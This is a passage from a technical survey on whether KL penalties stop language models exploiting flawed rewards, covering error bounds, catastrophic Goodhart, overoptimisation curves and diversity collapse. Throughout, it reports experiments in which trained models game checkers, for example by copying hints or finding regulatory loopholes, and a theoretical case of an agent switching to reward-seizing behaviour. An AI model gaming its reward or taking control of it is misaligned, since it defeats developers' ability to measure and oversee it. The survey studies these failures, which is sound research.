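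As long as Z is finite for some β, the same reasoning applies to any proxy that correlates positively with the true reward on the base model's outputs, which is how Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy. For any such proxy, a strong enough penalty makes the penalised optimum better than the base model. This is probably the most general argument for the KL penalty, but it doesn't establish how strong the penalty must be, and the improvement at that strength might be tiny.

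Some exploits are harmless at every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers checkers that give 1 to every correct answer but also to some wrong ones. Answers with equal rewards get equal multipliers, so for any one prompt the wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers in the Gibbs target as in the base model. If D scored 1 instead of 3, it would make up one in 71 of the accepted answers at every β, and the true reward would rise steadily from 0.70 towards 0.986 as β fell. A small β is dangerous in the table because D scores higher than the correct answers, not merely because the checker accepts it.

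### A bound on the error that training can gain

In practice nobody has a table like this, but a developer might know roughly how large the proxy's errors are, and one guarantee requires only that information.

Write e(y) for the error of output y, meaning its proxy reward minus its true reward. Let ē be the average error under the base model. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number λ,

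ln( average of exp(λ(e − ē)) under the base model ) ≤ λ²σ²/2.

Roughly, this condition requires large errors to be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, which meets the condition exactly.

The bound follows from the identity behind the Gibbs target. Set β = 1 and put any function f in place of the reward. Since KL(π‖π\*) cannot be negative, the average of f under π, minus KL(π‖π₀), is at most ln Z. Now choose f = λ(e − ē) for some positive λ. Then ln Z is the left-hand side of the sub-Gaussian condition, and so

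λ × (average error under π − ē) ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2KL)/σ, leaves

error gained ≤ σ √(2 KL(π‖π₀)).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this inequality for any reward function whose values are sub-Gaussian under the base model, and nothing prevents one from applying it to the error. The gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the error gained. **True reward therefore rises whenever the proxy gain exceeds σ√(2KL).**

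The inequality holds for any model at a given KL divergence from the base model, however the developer produced it. For example, a developer can sample n answers from the base model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Mroueh shows that, under mild conditions, the KL divergence of this procedure is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. With 16 samples that is 1.84 nats, so the procedure can gain at most 1.92σ of error. For a trained language model, the bound uses the divergence of the whole answer, which adds up over tokens. An average of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens gives 10 nats and a bound of about 4.5σ.

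Suppose the true rewards of the base model's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the errors are independent of them and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. The Gibbs target's exponential weighting then shifts the means of both distributions without changing their standard deviations.

- The expected proxy reward rises by 1.25/β.
- The bound allows at most 0.56/β of that to be error.
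- The expected true reward must therefore rise by at least 0.69/β. It actually rises by 1/β.

So the guarantee works here at every β, and it isn't far from the truth. (The proxy gain in this case is also exactly proportional to √KL. Korbak and colleagues mention that earlier experiments had found such a relationship and that the Bayesian reading did not yet explain it. Roughly normal rewards would be one explanation.)

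The bound does much worse in the four-output example. The error is 3 for D and zero for every other output, so its standard deviation under the base model is only 0.30. But a normal distribution that narrow would almost never produce an error of 3, and the base model produces one in every hundred outputs, so the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is 0.98. At β = 1 the bound allows an error of 0.58 against a proxy gain of 0.32, so it cannot guarantee an improvement, although the true reward did rise. It cannot guarantee one at any other β in this example either, so a developer who relied on it would have to give up the whole range in which the penalty helps.

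*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a version of the bound for errors known only to lie in an interval of width M. The average error can then grow by at most M√(KL/2), which corresponds to σ = M/2. According to the paper, this bound can be loose and doesn't guarantee any improvement in the task. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 2, and the bound then exceeds 1 once the divergence passes half a nat. The proxy can never overrate a model by more than 1 on average, so if the base model has little average error, the bound adds no information beyond half a nat.

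*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a limit on KL divergence also keeps the probability of hacking low if it was already low in the base model. In the example, raising the probability of D from 1% to 10% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.14 nats, and raising it to 50% requires at least 1.61, however the probabilities of the other outputs change. A limit of 0.14 nats therefore keeps the exploit below 10%. The guarantee is of little use if the base model already exploits the checker in a tenth of its answers.

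The square-root inequality also applies to the true reward, so it limits how much training can improve on the base model, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also notes. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on the base model's rewards and the trained model's KL divergence from the base model. If the base model rarely does well, a penalty strong enough to be safe may leave little room for improvement.

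### When the error is light-tailed and independent

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, offer a more optimistic result. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true reward, or utility, and X is the error. They prove that the expected V of the penalised optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero, under the following assumptions.

1. V and X are both light-tailed under the base model, meaning that extreme values become rare at least as fast as some exponential.
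2. V has no upper limit.
3. The distribution of U is continuous.
4. V and X are independent under the base model.

The formal statement leaves out the fourth assumption, but the paper's later discussion shows that the theorem requires it. The last step of the printed proof also seems to assume the conclusion. There is a short direct argument, though. The Gibbs target multiplies the base probability by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. V therefore has the same distribution as it would under a perfect proxy, and a smaller β always means more true reward.

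This argument requires Z to be finite. Normal tails are thin enough to ensure that even when β is small, but exponential tails, which count as light here, are not. If the standard deviation of the error in the normal example above were raised from 0.5 to 2, error would make up four fifths of the proxy gain, but the true reward would still rise by 1/β. With heavy-tailed error, the true reward is not assured to rise, since Kwa and colleagues prove that some models then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

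In the four-output example, by contrast, the true reward collapses as β falls even though the error is bounded and therefore light-tailed. The error there is not independent of the true reward, because all of it is on one worthless output.

Kwa and colleagues show by counterexample that independence can't be replaced with the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In their example, the true reward V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. They model optimisation here as keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. Nearly all the outputs that pass a high threshold come from the middle band, where the errors are, so the average true reward stops improving. They put its limit at 0, the base model's average. The limit should be 1, because outputs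 near the top of the band pass more often than those lower down. Either way, it doesn't grow without limit. The average true reward under the Gibbs target also tends to 1.

To see how realistic the two main assumptions are, Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. On 30,000 random token sequences, the smaller model's scores also looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Mixing the best one they found into the Llama model's output 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. These results are evidence in the penalty's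 favour, although the search did not cover the whole space, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

Independence looks much less plausible. Kwa and colleagues write that it "seems to be violated in practice". Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that true reward declines when a model is trained too hard on a learned reward, which shouldn't happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent. Since the tails looked light, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has. The four-output example also gives reason to doubt independence, because its errors cluster on bad outputs, which is what people usually mean by an exploit.

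### Whether non-zero probability rules out collapse

The guarantees so far concern proxy exploitation. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* explicitly addresses diversity collapse. The paper trains one model to plant errors in mathematical solutions and another to catch them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both. Its appendix notes that the Gibbs target multiplies each base probability by an exponential, which is always positive, so if the base model gives every output some probability, the target does too. A corollary titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse" concludes that the error-planting model cannot collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

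The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't establish much about variety. At β = 0.1 in the four-output example, every output still has a positive probability, but a good answer turns up about once in seven million samples, and C about once in 370 billion. Anyone using this model would in practice see only D. According to the appendix, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as β goes to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the corollary's title.

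Full support also doesn't depend on the penalty. A softmax gives every output a positive probability, so a language model trained without any penalty still has full support after any finite number of steps, even if it has collapsed in practice. Entropy is more informative. In the example, it is 1.07 nats for the base model and 1.13 at β = 0.5, but only 0.12 at β = 0.25. In the paper's experiments, removing the entropy bonus lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, but the experiments don't test how varied the planted errors were, so they don't establish whether the penalty preserves diversity.

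A better argument for the penalty's effect on variety concerns outputs that tie on reward. Plain reward maximisation doesn't determine how to split probability among them, but the penalised objective has a single optimum, in which they keep their base-model proportions. If D is removed from the example, A and B stay at five to two however small β becomes. This protects B from the drift that Sinha and colleagues described, provided training reaches the optimum.

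### What the guarantees require

The square-root bound requires a value for σ, which is hard to estimate because it depends on rare outputs. Suppose a developer drew 100 samples from the base model in the four-output example and had experts score each one. There is a 37% chance that none would be D. The measured error would then be zero, and the bound would appear to show that any proxy gain was real. A larger sample would detect this exploit, but not one that the base model produces once in a million answers.

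The penalty also has to be the right strength. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* explains that too strong a penalty holds the model to the base model's level, while too weak a penalty lets it exploit the proxy. A good setting therefore depends on having a reasonably good base model or a reasonably good proxy. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 turns a clear improvement into a clear loss. Doubling all the proxy rewards would have the same effect, because only the ratio r/β enters the target. A value of β that worked with one reward model may therefore fail with another. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading helps little in choosing such settings.

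Finally, the β table, the theorem for independent errors and the argument about ties all describe the Gibbs target, and a real training run may end somewhere else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. In one comparison it cites, the penalty yielded more proxy reward at the same distance but no more true reward. The square-root bound still holds for a run that misses the target, since it applies to any model whose divergence is known. The other results apply only to the target, and a small β makes this problem worse. A model's shortfall in penalised reward is β times its divergence from the target, so at β = 0.05 a run that comes within 0.1 of the best possible score can still be 2 nats from the target.

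## When the KL penalty leaves a flawed reward open to exploitation

A KL penalty can fail even if training finds the model that scores best on the penalised objective. This can happen if a few outputs have enormous reward errors, if the base model already produces an exploit fairly often, if the base model is unsure how people would act in an unfamiliar situation, or if a task has so many steps that tiny changes add up. Before they had these explanations, researchers had already measured how a model's true reward tends to rise and then fall as the model moves away from its base.

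### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring this exploitation with human judges would take a huge number of labels because the effects are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. They recorded how the gold score changed with KL divergence from the base model. With either method, the gold score could rise to a peak and then fall, which they called overoptimisation.

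For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

gain in gold score = d (a − b ln d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b (α and β in the original, renamed because β here is the penalty strength) depend on the size of the proxy reward model and how much data it was trained on. The gain peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = a/b. Between these two points, d grows by a factor of e and the KL divergence by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of 10 nats, the fitted curve would return to the base model's score at about 74 nats.

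If true reward depends only on distance, as this curve implies, a KL penalty can only determine where on the curve training stops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly reports that explicit penalties often achieve little beyond what early stopping does. In practice, developers can't see the gold score, so they don't know where the curve peaks.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn directly from people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact formula probably matters less than the rise and fall. Correcting for answer length, a familiar exploit, did not stop the decline and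 may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect, so a developer can't use these results to work out how much divergence is safe for a given dataset. The fitted curves also don't explain why true reward falls.

### A few enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues give one possible explanation. The light-tailed guarantee requires the probability of extreme errors to fall at least exponentially with their size. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

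Suppose that under the base model the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The average error is only 2, but huge errors do occur. Now suppose a slightly changed model occasionally produces an output from far out in this tail and otherwise behaves like the base model.

| Probability moved | Errors it moves to | Base probability of such errors | Gain in expected proxy reward | Reverse KL (nats) |
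|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | at least 100 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | at least 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | above 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | at least 10,000 | 0.003 |

Each row has a higher proxy reward and a smaller divergence than the row above it. Moving probability p onto outputs with base probability q adds roughly p ln(p/q) nats of divergence. In the first row, the extreme outputs become a million times likelier, but the logarithm of a million is only 13.8, and it is multiplied by a p of just 1%. A stronger penalty doesn't help. Even at β = 1,000, the model in the second row scores at least 980 more than the base model on the penalised objective.

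The general proof works the same way. Let q(t) be the base probability of an error above t, and suppose the policy moves probability c/t onto those errors. For large t, the expected reward rises by at least about c, and the KL divergence is at most (c/t) × (−ln q(t)). "Heavy-tailed" means that −ln q(t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, where q(t) = exp(−t), the same shift gives a KL divergence of about c nats, however large t is.

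There is no Gibbs target in this case because the penalised objective has no maximum at any β. The formula for the target is also undefined, because exp(r/β) grows faster than the tail shrinks, which makes Z infinite. The square-root bound on error does not apply either, since no value of σ is large enough to satisfy its condition.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, it can't rise much above the base model's level when the divergence is close to zero. So these models gain unlimited proxy reward and essentially no true reward. "Catastrophic" may suggest something worse than this. In the first row only 1% of outputs change, so a true reward between 0 and 1 could fall by at most 0.01. If an occasional absurd output does no harm, the result is a wasted training run, but the harm could be much greater in a system whose rare outputs can do serious damage.

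The problem also arises without KL divergence, when Kwa and colleagues model optimisation as keeping only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the remaining outputs approaches the base model's average as the threshold rises. An output that passes a very high threshold almost always does so because of a huge error, which is unrelated to its quality.

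They don't claim that training would find such models, since other models also do well on the penalised objective. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true reward might grow too. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The model can then raise its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, but to stay at the target it has to use them less often or give worse ordinary answers. Once the proxy reward is large, using the exploits less often loses far more reward than giving worse ordinary answers.

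Kwa and colleagues accept that real rewards have a maximum, since a language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts. They still count a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over the range it covers. They say a bounded or light-tailed reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

Capping the reward guarantees that an optimum exists, but that optimum may still be bad. If the developer in the example caps the reward at B, the base model reaches the cap with probability 1/B², and the Gibbs target multiplies this by exp(B/β). Outputs that reach the cap therefore stay rare only if β is well above B/(2 ln B), which is about 11 for a cap of 100 and about 540 for a cap of 10,000. Capping can also distort a reward whose extreme values are accurate. As Kwa and colleagues note, clipping the profits in a stock-trading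 system's reward would remove its incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, and they looked mostly light-tailed. On texts written by Llama, the larger model's highest scores were lower than an exponential tail would produce. The researchers also used the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a power-law tail is from the largest observations. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should stabilize as it includes more observations, but it never did on these texts.

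Random samples provide little information about outputs as rare as the exploits in the table. The search for extreme scores used a method adapted from attacks on chatbots' safety training, which repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. The Gibbs target would give this text a noticeable probability only if β were below about 0.0014. However, the text is close to gibberish, with a log probability of about −10 per token. A fluent text that the reward model wrongly scored highly would incur a far smaller KL penalty.

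Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured mainly to a lack of independence between error and true reward. But they do not rule out that the OpenAI reward models used in those earlier experiments have heavier tails than the open models.

### Exploits that the base model already produces

Producing an exploit every time requires a KL divergence of −ln q nats from the base model, where q is the exploit's probability under the base model. The divergence is 1,340 nats for the gibberish above, 6.9 for an exploit that appears in one of every thousand base model outputs, and 2.3 for one that appears in one of every ten. A KL penalty is therefore a poor defence against exploits that the base model already produces, though it works well against gibberish.

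Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, offer some evidence that such exploits are common. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations as they stood before a known loophole was closed. They trained an open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to propose plans that scored well under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule to close it, which pushed the model towards others.

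The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, but the base model found 54% without any training when the researchers sampled from it equally often. Most of the loopholes were probably already within the base model's ordinary range of outputs, which a KL penalty penalizes only lightly.

Capping the reward at 2 didn't prevent exploitation either. Each plan's reward depended on its rank within its group and on whether it beat the previous best. The researchers conclude that "scaling penalties or regularising training only slows exploration without suppressing it". We would expect this if the exploits incurred little penalty, but the conclusion covers penalties and regularisers together and doesn't single out KL.

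*Verifier Errors in RLVR* explains that the KL penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. The penalty therefore can't block a small change that exploits the reward while allowing an equally small one that improves the answers. The paper considers a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p₀ be the share of the base model's answers that the checker accepts, and β the weight of the penalty. If training starts at the base model and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence can never exceed (1 − p₀)/β, because the penalised objective never falls below its starting value and the accepted share can't exceed 1. The probability of an accepted wrong answer can then change by at most √(KL/2), where KL is that divergence.

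This guarantee is weak with realistic numbers. Suppose the checker accepts half of the base model's answers, and the developer wants to be sure that hacking grows by no more than 10 percentage points. The two inequalities then require a β of at least 25. At that strength, the Gibbs target raises the accepted share only from 50% to 51%, so securing the guarantee means giving up almost all learning.

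The same paper proves that if the checker's verdicts are the only information about correctness, nobody can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Two worlds could have the same checker, with the accepted answers that are right in one being wrong in the other. Training would run identically in both, so an update that removes errors in one would remove correct answers in the other. The proof covers KL penalties because they depend only on the probabilities assigned by the trained and reference models. However, it treats every pattern of checker errors as possible. Developers can usually rule some out, so a penalty may well help in a particular case.

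One of the paper's experiments looks like such a case. Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the checker tested only the last two. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

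The Gibbs target would have done much better here. It keeps accepted answers in their base proportions, so about half of them would have been correct if the fine-tuned model reproduced its training mixture. Audits did better still, with the model reaching 95.2% correctness after the researchers revealed the true correctness of only a quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the training accordingly.

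*Wrong the Same Way* describes a case where the KL penalty does harm. The researchers trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, a setup small enough to compute the exact probability of every answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right product and one particular wrong answer. The base model was right 44% of the time, and on average 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

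When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 13% to 2.5%. The checker rejected a given wrong answer on the other 63 problems, and because all the problems share the same network weights, learning to avoid it there also made it rarer on the problem where it passed. Raising β to 0.3 returned hacking to the base model's level and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Accuracy could still have reached 0.87 with 13% of accepted answers wrong, so roughly a third of the drop came from the penalty holding back ordinary improvement rather than from hacking.

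The effect reverses when the same wrong answer passes on every problem, because training on any of them no longer makes that answer less likely. There, at a higher learning rate, training raised the hacked share by 60 percentage points. A penalty that kept the base model's proportions would have prevented this. So the penalty helps if the base model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers is better than the one training would reach without it, and does harm if it is worse. The digit-replacement experiment seems to fit, since copying the hint works on every prompt. But the multiplication network is extremely small and the researchers planted its errors, and nobody has yet measured how widely the same wrong answers recur across prompts in large language models.

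### Base models that are only guessing

The base model may also differ from what the developer trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model that learned to imitate trusted people. Training with the KL penalty keeps the new model close to the imitation, but the developer wants it to stay close to the people.

A trained model can stay close in KL divergence to a base model that closely imitates people, yet diverge greatly from the people themselves. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the base model, having seen a limited number of examples, gives it a probability of 1%. The people's divergence from the base model is just 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A trained model that also takes the action 1% of the time has no divergence from the base model, but its divergence from the people is infinite.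 Even if it took the action every time, its divergence from the base model would be only 4.6 nats.

Their main theorem applies this to situations that nobody has demonstrated. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave. A hypothesis's starting weight halves for every extra bit in the program that describes it, and the weight falls when the hypothesis predicts badly. The argument has four steps.

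1. Take any hypothesis that fits the behaviour seen so far.
2. Change it to "the people act this way until event E happens, and after that they do whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward". Describing the change takes some number of extra bits, Δ.
3. If E has never happened, the two hypotheses have made identical predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. The changed hypothesis keeps at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
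4. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). A model that switches to that behaviour pays at most Δ ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

The switch adds this KL divergence only once, however long the model goes on acting. If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would add 69 nats. A language model that drifts from its base by 0.05 nats per token reaches the same total in about 1,400 tokens. Any KL limit loose enough for ordinary work over a long period might therefore also allow the switch, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way.

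More training data helps little. It corrects the imitator's predictions in situations the data covers, but E can still be any simple event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

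How worrying this is depends on two further claims. The first is that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues find plausible for a capable system that could take control of its own reward. The second is that real language models resemble the ideal imitator, which no computer can run exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure in the form the theorem describes.

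They did look for signs of it in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. It supports the claim that training can exploit a base model's uncertainty. But the experiment doesn't test whether behaviour that earns nearly maximal reward is simple to describe, and the theorem implies a low KL penalty only if it is.

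Replacing KL with another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. Even if the base model imitated people perfectly, a limit of 0.01 on this distance would let the new model take any action 1% of the time, including one those people would never take. A KL limit would forbid that action entirely. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a base model that asks for help when it is unsure what the people it imitates would do. They have proofs for this proposal, but no practical way to build it yet.

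### Small changes over many steps

Penalties for agents usually compare the trained and base models action by action, which can be a poor measure of how much the outcome of a long task has changed. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and one of the actions available at each step breaks something permanently. The base model takes that action once in 100,000 steps, so about 1% of its runs end in breakage. A trained model takes it once in 1,000 steps, so 63% of its runs end in breakage, yet the divergence averages only about 0.002 nats per action over the run.

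Adding up the divergences instead of averaging them gives about 2.3 nats for a whole run, which is easier to notice. But suppose another model never breaks anything and only acts in a different style, diverging by 0.05 nats per action. Over 1,000 actions that comes to 50 nats, so a penalty on actions is more than twenty times as large for the harmless change.

The alternative is to compare the two models' visit counts for each state and action. The base model spends about 0.5% of its time in the broken state, and the trained model spends about 37%. The breakage then produces a KL divergence of about 1.3 nats, while the change of style still produces 0.05, so the harmful change now receives the larger penalty.

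Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty in several environments known for reward hacking, using a second neural network to estimate the difference in visit counts. Penalising this difference led to higher true reward than the per-action penalty in every environment. Their preferred version measures the difference with chi-squared divergence. In some environments, they found it hard to tune a per-action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement. The distinction matters less for a chatbot that writes one answer and stops, because the divergences at each token add up to the divergence of the whole answer, and the reward depends only on that answer.

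A penalty based on visit counts doesn't always solve the problem. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this kind of penalty in four small grid worlds. In one, called Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty tile at the bottom gives a bonus that encourages it to push the box down. For each world, they trained a safe policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the flawed reward, and an ideal policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty strength would give the ideal policy the highest score of the three.

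There are two requirements. To beat the safe policy, the ideal policy must gain more proxy reward than it pays in penalty, which puts an upper limit on β. To beat a hacking policy that earns more and has moved further, it needs the penalty to outweigh the hack's extra reward, which puts a lower limit on β:

(J_hack − J_ideal) / (D_hack − D_ideal) < β < (J_ideal − J_safe) / D_ideal.

Here J is a policy's proxy reward and D is its divergence from the safe policy. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, no β works.

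The four-output example shows how easily this can happen. In it, the safe policy is the base model, the ideal policy produces only A and B in their base proportions, and the hacking policy always produces D. Any β between 0.47 and 0.76 ranks the ideal policy first. If D's base probability were 5% instead of 1%, with the extra 4 percentage points taken from C, no β would do so, because it would have to be both above 0.76 and below 0.42.

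The table gives the share of ten training runs in which Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable β. They used each agent's estimates of action values to form a policy in two ways. The "softmax" policy picks actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value, and the "mostly greedy" policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, except for 5% random exploration.

| Policy type | Divergence on visit counts | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
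|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | Root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy | Root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no β worked in any run. The other results depend heavily on the type of policy, which suggests that the exact percentages mean little. Still, most are at or near zero, and a developer would need one β that works in general, not a different one for each run.

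A penalty that fails this test can still help, because the test compares only three policies and the optimum may be a fourth. In the 5% version of the four-output example, no β ranks the ideal policy first, but proxy and true reward are still positively correlated under the base model, so a strong enough penalty gives a Gibbs target with a higher true reward than the base model. Passing the test doesn't guarantee an improvement, either. In the original example, β = 0.6 ranks the ideal policy above the other two, yet the Gibbs target at that strength has a true reward of 0.68, slightly below the base model's 0.70.

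## Why the KL-regularised optimum can itself lack diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that, under common settings, a model at the exact optimum of the penalised objective often would not give varied answers, even if the reward had no exploits and computing power were unlimited. Their analysis starts from the formula for the Gibbs target, which multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and divides the result by a total, Z.

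### The ratio of two outputs

Z is practically impossible to compute for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. But it is the same for every output, so it cancels when we divide one output's target probability by another's:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

At the KL-regularised optimum, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities is their ratio under the base model times an exponential of their reward difference. For a given KL coefficient, we can calculate it exactly from the two base probabilities and the two rewards.

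If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one is 2.7 times as likely as the other in the target distribution when β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A model that matched this target would practically never produce the second output, even though it might be nearly as good.

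A larger β keeps both outputs, but it also keeps bad ones. GX-Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. With a weak penalty, the trained policy collapsed onto the highest-scoring output. With a strong one, it covered the good outputs better, though still unevenly, and gave more probability to poor ones. For example, suppose two good answers are equally likely under the base model and score 1 and 0.9, while all bad answers score 0. To keep the good answers within a factor of two of each other, β must be at least 0.144. At β = 0.144, a bad answer's probability relative to the best answer is 1,024 times lower than under the base model. That is enough if the base model is usually right, but if only one in a thousand of its answers is good, more than half of the target distribution's answers will still be bad.

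The formula compares single outputs, but a mode of a language model contains many. The ratio of two modes' probabilities under the target is their ratio under the base model times the ratio of their average values of exp(r/β), with each average taken over the base model's outputs in that mode. When β is small, the highest-scoring outputs dominate these averages. Suppose a base model writes poems about the sea and poems about war equally often, and the average reward is the same for both. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for sea poems and 0.9 for war poems, the target at β = 0.1 contains about 13,000 sea poems for every war poem. Slightly noisier scores for one topic would have the same effect.

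### Equal rewards and rare answers

When A and B have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so A stays 2.5 times as likely as B at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with two outputs of equal reward. One was 15 times as likely as the other before training, and this ratio was the same afterwards.

This matters most for verifiable rewards, which usually give 1 to every correct answer. Lowering β then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a rare one never catches up with a common one. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model (the base model restricted to answers that the checker accepts), and that factor approaches one divided by the base model's share of correct answers. If the base model is right half the time, no correct answer can more than double in probability, so a proof that it produces once in 10,000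 attempts will turn up at most once in 5,000.

If the rewards and the base probabilities both differ, there can be one value of β at which two outputs are equally likely:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (ln π₀(y₁) − ln π₀(y₂)).

Here y₂ is the output with the higher reward and the lower base probability. The target gives y₂ more probability than the other output only when β is below this value. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the rewards were 0.75 and 1 and the base log probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95, so the more probable output should switch at β ≈ 0.132. The switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. For A and the exploit D in the four-output example, the switch comes at β ≈ 0.51.

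Only a narrow range of β keeps both outputs common. In that simulation, their probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only for β between about 0.10 and 0.21. With three or more good outputs, there may be no such range. A single β can make them all equally likely only if their log base probabilities decrease linearly as their rewards increase, which is unlikely with ordinary rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, therefore changes the rewards.

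### Why the direction of the KL divergence is not the explanation

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a textbook rule about KL divergence does not apply to reward optimisation. The rule is that minimising reverse KL makes a model fit one mode, while minimising forward KL makes it cover them all. Because of this rule, researchers often blame lost diversity on reverse KL, and some have switched to a forward KL penalty.

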